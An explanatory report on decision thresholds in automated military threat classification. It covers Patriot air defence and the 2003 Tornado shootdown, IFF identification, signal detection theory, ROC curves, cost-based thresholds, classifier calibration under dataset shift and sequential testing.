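# Decision thresholds in automated threat classification: false alarms and the time left for human verification

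## How a weapon system decides that something is a threat

Automated threat classification uses software to judge, from radar and other sensor data, whether a weapon should attack an object. Armed forces have used it in air and missile defence since the Cold War, because a missile may leave a crew only seconds or minutes to react, and they now use related software to find targets on the ground. The software can mistakenly label a harmless object a threat or let a real threat pass. A further check may catch either mistake, but it takes time, and a defender who checks for too long loses the chance to fire.

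Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force jet returning to base, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery's radar display had shown a track coming down towards it, marked with the symbol for a missile that homes on radars. The battery sent a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

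### From radar echo to track

The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) lists the usual steps in order: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, assess. Nearly every step combines a measurement with a rule, and people wrote most of the rules long before the detected object appeared.

A radar calculates an object's position from the direction and delay of its echo. The receiver also picks up noise and echoes from rain, birds and the ground, so the processor must discard signals below a cut-off. A signal that passes the cut-off is called a detection. Under American joint doctrine (*JP 3-01*, in the edition before the 2023 reissue), a detection becomes a track only after a machine process or a human operator has evaluated it.

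A track is a digital record of one object over time. The radar supplies a series of positions, which the software attributes to one object and uses to compute its speed, heading, altitude and rate of descent. Any mistake here carries through to the later steps. There may even be no object at all. The engineering psychologist Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a false missile track that electromagnetic interference produced on a Patriot's radar.

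### What it is and whose it is

The radar measures only an object's motion and perhaps the strength of its echo, so the software classifies the track by comparing it with stored profiles of different kinds of object. In these profiles, a ballistic missile follows a high arc, a cruise missile usually flies low, and an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's emissions, heads for the radar.

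Identification determines whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The Army's manual treats classification as part of identification, and counts nationality among the features that classification establishes, but this report separates the two because they draw on different evidence. *JP 3-01* divides evidence about identity into positive and procedural. Positive identification relies on evidence about the object itself, such as a visual sighting, a coded reply or an authenticated voice report of its position. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. Commanders set routes, altitudes and times for friendly aircraft, and crews presume that an aircraft that keeps to them is friendly. If an aircraft breaks them and nothing else identifies it, crews may presume it is hostile. A logic tree called the identification matrix converts this evidence into a label. Some systems,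 including the Patriot and the American Navy's Aegis warships, can run this step with no person involved. That is faster when there are many aircraft, but the doctrine warns that it can lead to mistaken attacks on friends and civilians, and that the software can also label an enemy aircraft friendly and so prevent an attack on it.

The coded reply comes from IFF, short for identification friend or foe. An interrogator on the ground or in an aircraft transmits a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified sends back a code. IFF has several modes, which can be used alone or in parallel. Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code. Mode 4, the encrypted military mode in use in 2003, is harder to imitate. For identification to work, the transponder must be working, both sides must have current codes, and the interrogator must use a mode that the transponder supports. The Patriot battery in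 Kuwait had a working Mode 4 interrogator but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, while silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a dead power supply also gives no valid reply. The more often the equipment fails, the weaker this evidence is. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the American defence secretary, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the 2003 Iraq war and that earlier training exercises had shown the same weakness.

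Classification and identification can also affect each other. The Patriot's software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. This is partly reasonable, since enemy missiles do not reply, but it allows one broken transponder to corrupt both the classification and the identification. A crew that sees "missile" and "no reply" on the display may treat them as independent signs, even though the "missile" classification is partly based on the missing reply.

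### The same track under two sets of criteria

Because the label depends on the profiles, two systems with identical radars can classify the same object differently. In a hypothetical example, both track an object at 5,500 metres that flies at 250 metres per second, descends roughly towards the radar and gives no reply. System A, whose criteria are wide enough to cover any anti-radiation missile on the world market, could classify it as a missile, while System B, whose programmers had one enemy's fast missile in mind, might not.

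| Criterion | The track | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 m/s | above 200 m/s: met | above 600 m/s: not met |
| Altitude | 5,500 m | below 15,000 m: met | below 15,000 m: met |
| Heading | 8° off the radar | within 15°: met | within 5°: not met |
| IFF | no reply | no reply: met | no reply: met |
| Label | | anti-radiation missile | unknown aircraft |

System B will endanger fewer friendly aircraft, but it will miss a slower missile that the enemy bought without the programmers' knowledge. The real Patriot criteria of 2003 resembled System A's because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry called them "very broad" and thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

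### Ranking the threat and deciding to fire

An object labeled hostile must still go through threat evaluation before it can be given top priority. The Army defines threat evaluation as working out what the object is heading for, where it will strike and when. This step uses the object's course and speed from the sensor, along with a list in the rules of what the battery is defending, in order of priority. Weapons assignment then pairs the threat with a launcher.

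The same calculation sets the time available, which runs from first detection to the last moment when firing can still work. An object that a radar detects at 60 kilometres, closing at 600 metres per second, will arrive in 100 seconds. If the defender has to hit it at least 12 kilometres out, the interception must happen by second 80, and if the interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there, the last useful launch comes at second 60. Tracking, classification, the IFF query and any human check must all fit into those 60 seconds. With enough time, the defender can also take a second shot if the first misses. The Army's manual describes a method called shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew fires, sees whether it has hit, and fires again if not. When there is too little time for that, a unit that needs more than one shot may launch two missiles almost together. A long check can therefore rule out shoot-look-shoot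 even if it ends well before the last launch point.

A person or a machine must then decide whether to fire. American doctrine separates the authority to identify a track from the authority to engage it, and commanders set the limits on engagement through a weapons control status. In ordinary military usage, "free" lets crews fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, "tight" limits them to targets they have identified as hostile, and "hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Changing the status can therefore make the same unknown track a legitimate target or put it off limits, even if the sensor data have not changed.

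The class label also affects who decides whether to engage. *JP 3-01* gives an example in which individual firing units may engage missiles on their own authority, to save time, while the decision on enemy aircraft stays with a sector commander or higher. If a system in this arrangement misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, the decision also moves down to the people with the narrowest view of the airspace, which removes a check when it would be most useful.

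Engagement runs from launch to impact. According to Hawley, a Patriot operator can abort the missile in flight, which leaves some chance to correct a mistake after launch. Assessment follows, and if the target has survived, the sequence resumes from an earlier step.

### Errors, base rates and verification

Every label falls into one of four cells. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the thirty days of the 2003 war, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The counts below apply these figures to a hypothetical system that caught all nine missiles but wrongly labelled one sortie in a thousand as a threat.

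| | Object is a threat | Object is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| System labels it a threat | Correct alarm: 9 | False positive (false alarm): 41 |
| System does not label it a threat | False negative (miss): 0 | Correct pass: 40,959 |

The base rate is the share of real threats among everything the system detects, here about 0.02 per cent. At that rate, a system that correctly classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless flights still produces more than four false alarms for each true one. The actual error rate in 2003 was far lower, but two of the eleven Patriot engagements that Hawley counts were against friendly aircraft. Counting sorties also understates the number of chances for error, because with some 60 Patriot units deployed, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

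Verification is any check of a threat label before force is used, such as a look by a person, a reading from a second sensor, or a query to the object. *JP 3-01* urges units to resolve every ambiguity about a track before firing, within "tactical timelines", but accepts that commanders may not always manage this. Against many simultaneous attackers, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and run a higher risk of hitting friends to reduce the risk of a "leaker", a threat that gets through. The doctrine explicitly leaves the commander to decide whether to accept more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives.

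### Approval, veto and automatic fire

A weapon system may require a person to approve each shot, allow a person to veto it, or fire on its own. If nobody intervenes, the first kind of system does not fire, but the other two do.

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. If a crew is still undecided when time runs out, the mode therefore determines whether the system fires, even when the crew, the screen and the track are the same.

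Hawley, who worked on the Patriot over more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war the tolerance for mistakes would have been high. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of all kinds, and Hawley judged the inherited rules too "brittle" for this, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The first guidance to Patriot units was not to use the automatic mode. But engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take direct part in each step, so in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Automation was justified for that target, but it depends on the software first classifying the target correctly.

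Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is a warship's last layer of defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. It also has a manual mode, in which the computer recommends fire and an operator fires the gun. Sailors can override the automatic mode, but when a sea-skimming missile is seconds from the hull, few people could assess the track before the gun fired. In that case, sailors control little more than when to switch the system on.

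American policy draws its line elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the governing directive, and the international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes its definitions. An autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. On this wording a Patriot in automatic mode counts as autonomous, veto or no veto; the directive's term for that kind of arrangement is "operator-supervised". (Air defenders use "autonomous" in another sense as well, for a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters. That describes the crew's isolation and implies nothing about the software.)

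Sari points out that nobody has settled what "select" covers. An operator typically chooses a category, such as enemy vehicles matching certain parameters, and the weapon finds the objects that fit it. If selection includes choosing the category, people do part of the selecting even when the weapon is autonomous. This reading seems more useful for air defence, where people made much of the decision about a given track months earlier, when they wrote the criteria.

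### Imposed and chosen time pressure

In all the examples so far, the time available for a decision depends on the speed of the attacker's missile and the range of the radar. The defender can extend it only by preparing, with better sensors, earlier warning and quicker procedures. The American directive allows for this time pressure by exempting supervised systems from its special senior review when they defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fire at objects rather than people.

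In planned strikes, by contrast, analysts gather information about a building or a person, propose a target, and submit it for approval, often with the help of decision-support systems that sift data and recommend targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons by how their errors lead to harm. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. That person has a chance to stop the error but may also approve it.

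The attacking force then mostly controls how long a person spends reviewing a target. A target that will still be there tomorrow can wait for another photograph or a second analyst. The pressure to hurry comes from the force's own plans, such as how many targets a commander wants each day and how many people are available to review them. A mobile missile launcher is an intermediate case, because it may stay in view for only minutes. American doctrine has a separate procedure, dynamic targeting, for targets that appear unexpectedly and require rapid decisions. Even then, the attacker can usually let the target go and lose an opportunity, whereas a battery that lets an incoming missile go may lose whatever it was defending.

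## Theory: where to set the threshold

A battery crew with seconds to act and an analyst with days both have to turn uncertain evidence into a yes or a no. Signal detection theory, which grew largely out of work on radar, describes this decision mathematically. A simple count of mistakes reflects both how well a system can tell threats from harmless objects and how much evidence it requires before it labels something a threat, but the theory treats these two separately.

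### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the software combines all its measurements of an object into one score that tends to be higher for threats. An airliner in a steady climb would score low, and a friendly fighter diving towards the radar with a dead transponder would score high. On a chart of how often each score occurs, harmless objects form one hump and threats form another further to the right. Where the humps overlap, a score can come from either kind of object, so no rule based only on the score can avoid mistakes.

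In the simplest model, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same width. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the humps coincide and the score carries no information. If d′ is 4, a threshold halfway between the peaks misclassifies about 2.3 per cent of threats and the same percentage of harmless objects. A sharper radar, an additional sensor or better processing of the same signal increases d′.

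The decision threshold is the score above which the system labels an object a threat. Designers can set it anywhere without changing d′. A lower threshold catches more of the threats but also mislabels more of the harmless objects as threats.

A device's d′ can vary with its distance from the object. In *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) trained a neural network to recognise drones from one-second segments of sound, and set its threshold so that 1 per cent of background segments would cause a false alarm. It recognised 99 per cent of segments when the drone was within 50 metres, about 80 per cent at 50 to 100 metres, 52 per cent at 100 to 150 metres and 3 per cent at 150 to 200 metres. In the equal-width model, those rates correspond to a d′ that falls from about 4.7 to 0.4. The object is therefore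 hardest to classify when it is far away and the defender has the most time to check.

### The ROC curve

Every threshold produces a hit rate, the share of threats that the system labels as threats, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that it labels as threats. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system labels nothing a threat, and rises to the top right, where it labels everything a threat. When d′ is 0, the curve is a straight diagonal. The larger d′ is, the closer the curve bends towards the top left, where a system would catch every threat and raise no false alarms.

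Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, measured several points on two such curves, one for each of two programs that tried to detect drones in the same recordings. One program was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, using hand-chosen features of the sound. The other was a neural network using a chart of the frequencies present at each moment.

| False-alarm rate | Hits, random forest | Hits, neural network |
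|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.3% | 93.8% |
| 5% | 87.5% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 92.4% | 97.5% |

Relaxing the random forest's threshold from 1 to 5 per cent false alarms raises its hit rate by 15 percentage points but produces five times as many false alarms. Replacing the forest with the neural network at 1 per cent raises the hit rate by more than 21 points with no extra false alarms. Both used the same recordings, so the improvement came entirely from processing. The area under the curve, a common summary figure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification, was 0.966 for the forest and 0.991 for the network. It makes the difference look small because it averages over every threshold, including many that no air defender would use.

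A higher hit rate alone does not show that a system has improved. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) modelled an organisation whose staff must find errors after their automated checker fails. When the staff accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work rather than 5 per cent, the share of errors they detected rose from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent. Their skill at distinguishing errors from sound work was the same in both cases, with a d′ of about 0.86.

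### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

The best point on the curve depends on how bad each mistake is. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Let q be the probability, after considering all the evidence, that this particular object is a threat. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, because the shot is a mistake only if the object is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Firing is cheaper when

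q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) gives the same figure for a user who only wants as many correct decisions as possible. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so a defender should fire at some objects that are probably harmless.

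The probability q depends on the base rate, p, as well as on the sensor. Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in the form of odds. The odds that an object is a threat before anyone looks at it are p/(1 − p). Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed signal is from a threat than from a harmless object, gives the odds afterwards. Putting this into the rule above gives the threshold for the evidence itself:

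likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side contains the costs and the base rate but not d′, so a better sensor produces strong evidence more often but does not change how strong the evidence must be. Ralston derived this result for air defence, with a scale of five labels from "friend" to "hostile", in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation.

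Ralston's example has four invented sources of evidence: an IFF query, a visual check, automatic recognition of the aircraft type, and reports over a data network. Together they can produce 54 combinations of readings, and there are about 10 million billion possible rules for which combinations justify the label "hostile". Ralston reduces these to 55 by ranking the combinations by likelihood ratio. The first rule never permits the label, the second permits it only for the top combination, the third for the top two, and so on until the last rule always permits it. For each of these 55 rules, no alternative catches more enemies without also mislabelling more friends.

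The evidence for an enemy is strongest when an aircraft gives no IFF reply and the other three sources all indicate an enemy. On Ralston's figures, a missing reply is 2.25 times as probable from an enemy as from a friend, and the other readings are 5, 6 and 4 times as probable. If the sources err independently, the ratios multiply to 270. Ralston assumed that hitting a friend was worse than letting an enemy pass, and that nine in ten aircraft were friendly, so declaring an aircraft hostile required a ratio of 81. Few combinations reached it, and the system labelled only 13 per cent of enemies "hostile". When Ralston raised the friendly share to 99 per cent, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the required ratio rose to roughly 890. No combination could reach that, so the best rule under these assumptions was never to declare anything hostile.

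Better evidence can change this outcome. When Ralston added three more mediocre sources, the share of friends mislabelled at a setting that caught half of the enemies fell from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. However, multiplying the evidence from several sources depends heavily on their being independent, and the Patriot's "missile" label in 2003 was not independent of the missing IFF reply.

### A worked example with 4,000 friendly objects for each hostile one

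The Defense Science Board reported a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile for Iraq in 2003. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a figure invented here for illustration, the required likelihood ratio is 1/20 × 4,000, or 200.

For normal distributions of equal width, a score x standard deviations above the peak for harmless objects has a likelihood ratio of exp(d′x − d′²/2). The ratio equals 200 at x = d′/2 + ln(200)/d′. The table applies this threshold to 40,000 harmless objects and 10 threats.

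| | d′ = 3 | d′ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless peak | 3.27 | 3.56 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.055% | 0.019% |
| Threats caught, of 10 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| False alarms, of 40,000 | 22 | 7 |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 85% | 45% |
| Total cost, counting one false alarm as 1 | 143 | 22 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a d′ of 3 still misses six threats in ten. A commander who found this unacceptable might lower the threshold to halfway between the two peaks, where the system would catch more than nine of the ten but also label about 2,700 harmless objects as threats. Switching the system off would miss all ten threats, which is as bad as 200 false alarms. A low threshold can therefore be worse than no system at all, even when misses are weighted this heavily.

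The share of alarms that are false follows from the base rate:

false share = (1 − p) × F / [(1 − p) × F + p × H]

where F is the false-alarm rate and H the hit rate. At 4,000 to 1, a system that catches 93 per cent of threats must keep its false-alarm rate to about 0.023 per cent just to make half of its alarms genuine. An operator who has seen several alarms turn out to be harmless has therefore not necessarily found a fault. With a d′ of 3, a correctly set system would produce more than five false alarms for each true one.

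A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per object or per look. The table counts one decision per object, but a radar looks at the same aircraft repeatedly. If the false-alarm rate of 0.019 per cent applied separately to each of a million independent looks, it would produce about 190 false alarms. Reuter and colleagues make the same conversion for their microphones, where a 1 per cent rate on one-second segments means about 36 false alarms an hour if every segment can raise one. Successive looks at one object are not independent, so the real total is usually lower, but a small percentage alone is a poor guide to how often a crew will face a wrong label.

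The calculation also assumes that the defender must decide at once, on the evidence already available. A defender with time to gather more evidence has a third option besides firing and holding fire.

### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

The Neyman–Pearson rule requires neither error costs nor a base rate. The user sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, then picks the decision rule that catches the most threats within that limit. The best decision rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but the false-alarm limit now determines the threshold.

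This is practical because engineers can measure false alarms on harmless objects, which are plentiful, without estimating how often an enemy will attack. Reuter and colleagues set their threshold this way, using only background sound. Many radar receivers use a related method, constant false-alarm rate processing, which automatically raises the detection threshold where noise or clutter is stronger.

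The weakness of a fixed false-alarm rate is that it does not depend on the number of harmless objects. In the worked example, with a d′ of 3, a 1 per cent limit gives a hit rate of 75 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the cost-based rule, but it also produces 400 false alarms. If d′ rises to 5, the hit rate rises to 99.6 per cent but there are still 400 false alarms, because the whole improvement goes into catching threats. Under the cost-based rule, the same improvement raises the hit rate and also cuts false alarms from 22 to 7.

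Ralston also tried a stricter variant in which the system may call no more than 1 per cent of friends hostile and no more than 1 per cent of enemies friendly. If it can't apply either label to an object within these limits, it leaves the object unlabelled. Even mediocre sensors can meet the limits, but they leave a large share of objects unlabelled, and someone else has to decide about them.

### Who sets the costs and the base rate

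Ralston made command authorities responsible for estimating the costs and intelligence staff responsible for estimating the base rate. The costs depend on what an attacker is probably carrying, how vulnerable its likely targets are, and the military and political consequences of killing one's own side. Ralston thought staff could quantify some of this but could not avoid subjective judgement altogether. The rules then in use already contained such judgements, often as hidden assumptions that were hard to examine or teach.

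One of Ralston's sample verbal rules permits an attack only if a visual sighting or the type recogniser indicates an enemy, and neither IFF nor the data network indicates a friend. With Ralston's invented sensor figures, this rule permits fire in a case where the likelihood ratio is about 8 and forbids it in another where the ratio is 20. In the first case, the aircraft gives no IFF reply and the type recogniser classifies it as hostile, but an observer identifies it as friendly and the network has no information. In the second, the aircraft gives a friendly reply while the other three sources all indicate an enemy. A commander might defend the difference because pilots need to trust that a valid reply protects them, but whoever wrote the rule has put a value on that trust without stating it.

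Much of the choice of threshold happens in peacetime, when programmers write the classification profiles and planners decide which kind of war the default settings should suit. Commanders can adjust the result later, for instance through the weapons control status, but they may not know what base rate the programmers had in mind. The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but suited the 2003 war poorly.

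If designers expect one missile for every ten friendly aircraft and keep the cost ratio at 20, the required likelihood ratio is 0.5, so evidence that slightly favours a friendly aircraft is not enough to hold fire. With a d′ of 3, the system catches 96 per cent of missiles and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of friendly aircraft, which may be tolerable under a massed attack. In a war with 40,000 friendly flights and ten missiles, the same required likelihood ratio would be 400 times too low, and the system would mislabel about 4,100 of the flights even if every sensor worked properly.

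A single base rate for a whole war is also too crude. A satellite warning of a launch raises the odds that an object on the expected path is a missile, and a published airline timetable lowers the odds for an object on an air route. A system that could use this information would adjust its threshold from minute to minute with the same sensors. Ralston's method allows this, because a change in the base rate requires only a new multiplication.

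### Why a confidence score is not automatically a probability

Many modern classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.97 means a 97 per cent chance of a threat, and can be compared directly with the 5 per cent threshold above, only if the classifier is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changed conditions, uses the ordinary definition, under which a calibrated detector is correct about 80 per cent of the time when it gives a score of 0.8.

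The usual way of computing a neural network's scores does not guarantee that they match how often the network is right. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes the common final step, called softmax. The network computes a raw number for each class, raises the constant e to the power of each number, and divides each result by their sum. The outputs are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities must. If the raw numbers are 4 for "threat" and 0 for "harmless", softmax gives "threat" a score of 0.982. Doubling every raw number raises that score to 0.9997 but doesn't change the ranking of objects. In an example from the same paper, a network's scores were too close to 0 and 1, and a correction had to move them towards the middle.

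Engineers can make such a correction by comparing scores with outcomes on labelled test cases. One simple method, temperature scaling, divides the raw numbers by a constant. With two classes this keeps the ranking, so the ROC curve stays the same and the system distinguishes threats no better than before. But it changes which score corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a threat, and the cost-based rule needs that score.

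Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on the base rate in the data used to develop it. To get enough examples, developers often train and test on sets in which threats are far more common than in the field. Suppose half of the test objects are threats and the classifier gives an object a score of 0.99. The odds that it is a threat are 99 to 1, and because the odds in the test set were even to begin with, the likelihood ratio is also 99. Where harmless objects outnumber threats 4,000 to 1, the same evidence gives a probability of about 2.4 per cent. Under the cost-based rule, the system would hold fire, because the rule requires a likelihood ratio of 200, which corresponds to a test-set score just above 0.995.

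### When the field differs from the test

Correcting for a new base rate is simple arithmetic if threats and harmless objects still look as they did in testing, but often they do not. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) analyse covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct label does not. A camera tested in summer and used in winter may face something close to this. Dong and colleagues prove that calibration survives the shift exactly when, for each score, the average true probability among inputs with that score stays the same. Covariate shift therefore does not always ruin calibration, but a user cannot tell from the scores alone whether it has.

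Reuter and colleagues tested a fixed threshold under new conditions. They set it to give 1 per cent false alarms on background sound from their own microphones, then ran the detector on recordings from elsewhere without changing the threshold. On traffic noise the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent. On a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound, the version of the detector with the most varied training gave 2.5 per cent, and the errors were concentrated in a few sources: 16.8 per cent for washing machines, 16.2 per cent for chainsaws and 14.3 per cent for insects. The hit rate fell from 92 per cent on drones recorded with the team's own equipment to 83 per cent on other people's recordings, and to 66 per cent on the hardest set.

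Reuter and colleagues consider this a reasonably good transfer, and on average it is. But false alarms rose while hits fell, and moving the threshold along a single ROC curve cannot cause both. The curve itself was worse in the new conditions, so no new threshold could fully restore the old performance. The average also hides the local risk. A microphone post beside a forestry crew might have sixteen times the expected false-alarm rate with no change in settings.

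Testing can hide such losses when the test data resemble the training data too closely. Shulman used public data consisting of short clips cut from longer recordings. Dividing the clips at random puts neighbouring clips in both the training set and the test set. With this division, the random forest appeared to catch 93.7 per cent of drones at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. When Shulman kept all the clips from each recording in the same set, it caught 87.5 per cent.

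The drop can be much larger. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. It was right 96.8 per cent of the time on new images from the training locations and 22.8 per cent of the time in other locations. When Shaya trained and tested the network on images with the surroundings blanked out, accuracy in the other locations rose to 30.8 per cent, which indicates that the original network had partly learned the ground around the vehicles. In another experiment, the training images showed one group of vehicles only from an angle 45 degrees away from the test angle, and a second group from the test angle as well. The network labelled 89.5 per cent of the test images of the first group as vehicles from the second. This shows that a gap in a reference library can produce a definite wrong label where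 a user might expect "unknown", but Shaya did not record confidence scores, so the experiment does not establish how high the network scored those wrong labels.

A model's accuracy can vary widely from one combat video to another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied a general image model to military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It was right for 81 per cent of the vehicles in one video, 45 per cent in another and 88 per cent in the third, and they link the difference to video quality. The sample was small, at 289 images, but an army that used the d′ from any one of these videos in its calculations would have been wrong about at least one of the others.

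Training the correction on a wider range of material helps somewhat. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that calibration held up best under changed conditions when the correction step was also trained on images from outside the classifier's categories. An air force could similarly add recordings of unfamiliar aircraft, though it would have none of a missile that the enemy has not yet shown.

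### Lives as costs

Many people object to the cost-based rule because it places deaths on a common scale. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, openly compares the thousands of deaths that might follow from not launching with the fewer than ten that would follow from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Taken literally, these figures give a ratio of more than 100 to 1 in favour of firing.

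That comparison uses the worst outcome of a miss, while the rule requires the average one. If one missile in fifty would kill a thousand people and the rest would land harmlessly, a miss causes twenty deaths on average. Shooting down an aircraft with a crew of two causes two, so the ratio is 10 to 1. The threshold also depends on the interceptor's reliability. If it brings down every aircraft but only half of the missiles, firing at a real threat prevents half of the loss, and the required likelihood ratio in the worked example doubles from 200 to 400. Bertuccelli also doubted that signal detection theory fully described Patriot crews, who seemed not to change their threshold after seeing false targets, and suggested that a complete model would need to include time and pressure.

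Refusing to state a ratio does not remove it. The formula for the threshold also works in reverse:

C_FN / C_FP = [(1 − p) / p] / threshold likelihood ratio

If a battery fires at a likelihood ratio of 200 when friendly objects outnumber threats 4,000 to 1, its setting implies that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the enemy attacks more often and the odds become 400 to 1, the same setting implies that a miss is twice as bad. At the original odds of 4,000 to 1, the 1 per cent false-alarm limit from the Neyman–Pearson example implies that a miss is 335 times as bad with a d′ of 3 and about 9,500 times as bad with a d′ of 5. Buying better radars could therefore multiply the implied harm of a miss by 28 without anyone discussing whether it should change.

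Defenders of fixed limits can fairly reply that people need not think in costs to choose a limit. Someone may hold that a state must never exceed a certain risk to civilian aircraft, whatever it gains in exchange. That person does not mean to trade lives at 335 to 1, even though the limit implies that ratio. But people under the flight path and in the aircraft face the same risks whatever the reasons for the rule, and they can use the implied ratio to compare rules.

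Mathematics cannot determine the right ratio, but it can show how much the results depend on it. The table uses the same 40,000 harmless objects and 10 threats as before and varies only the weight given to a miss.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | d′ = 3: threats caught / false alarms | d′ = 5: threats caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 / 9 | 9.0 / 4 |
| 20 | 4.0 / 22 | 9.3 / 7 |
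| 100 | 6.1 / 127 | 9.6 / 24 |

With the weaker system, a commander who values a miss at 100 would catch twice as many threats as one who values it at 10, but would also raise more than a hundred extra false alarms. With the stronger system, both would catch at least nine of the ten threats, and the difference in false alarms would shrink to about twenty.

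## Theory: how long to wait and which cases to send to a person

A defender who does not have to decide immediately can look at the object again or ask someone else. Either choice takes time and is worthwhile only if it brings evidence the system does not already have.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The simple way to use several observations is to fix their number in advance, add up the evidence and apply one threshold at the end. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out an alternative for the American war effort in 1943 and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, Wald's test allows three decisions: accept one explanation, accept the other, or take another observation. The test ends early for an obviously harmless object and continues longer for an ambiguous one.

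In threat classification, the software would keep a running likelihood ratio for each object and multiply it by the ratio from each new look. It labels the object a threat when the running ratio reaches an upper bound, and harmless when it reaches a lower one. The bounds follow from the error rates that the user accepts. With α for the false-alarm rate and β for the miss rate, they are approximately

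upper bound = (1 − β) / α

lower bound = β / (1 − α)

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and a miss rate of 1 per cent, the upper bound is 990 and the lower bound is about 1/100. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying ratios, so the bounds can be written as their natural logarithms, +6.9 and −4.6.

Suppose the looks are independent and each has a d′ of 1. A look at a threat then adds 0.5 to the running sum on average, and a look at a harmless object subtracts 0.5, though single looks vary widely. A threat's sum has to rise by 6.9, which takes roughly 14 looks, and a harmless object's sum has to fall by 4.6, which takes roughly 9. The formulas in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) give 13.6 and 9.2. These formulas treat evidence as continuous, but with separate looks the sum usually overshoots the bound a little, so the real averages are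 about one look higher. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 29.3 looks at every object, because n such looks combine into a d′ of √n and these error rates require a d′ of 5.4.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer looks on average than the sequential test. Doerks and colleagues calculate that when the two error rates are equal, its saving over a test with a fixed number of looks is always between 36 and 75 per cent, and grows as the user demands greater accuracy. When the error rates differ, no minimum is guaranteed, but in this example the saving is 54 per cent for threats and 69 per cent for harmless objects.

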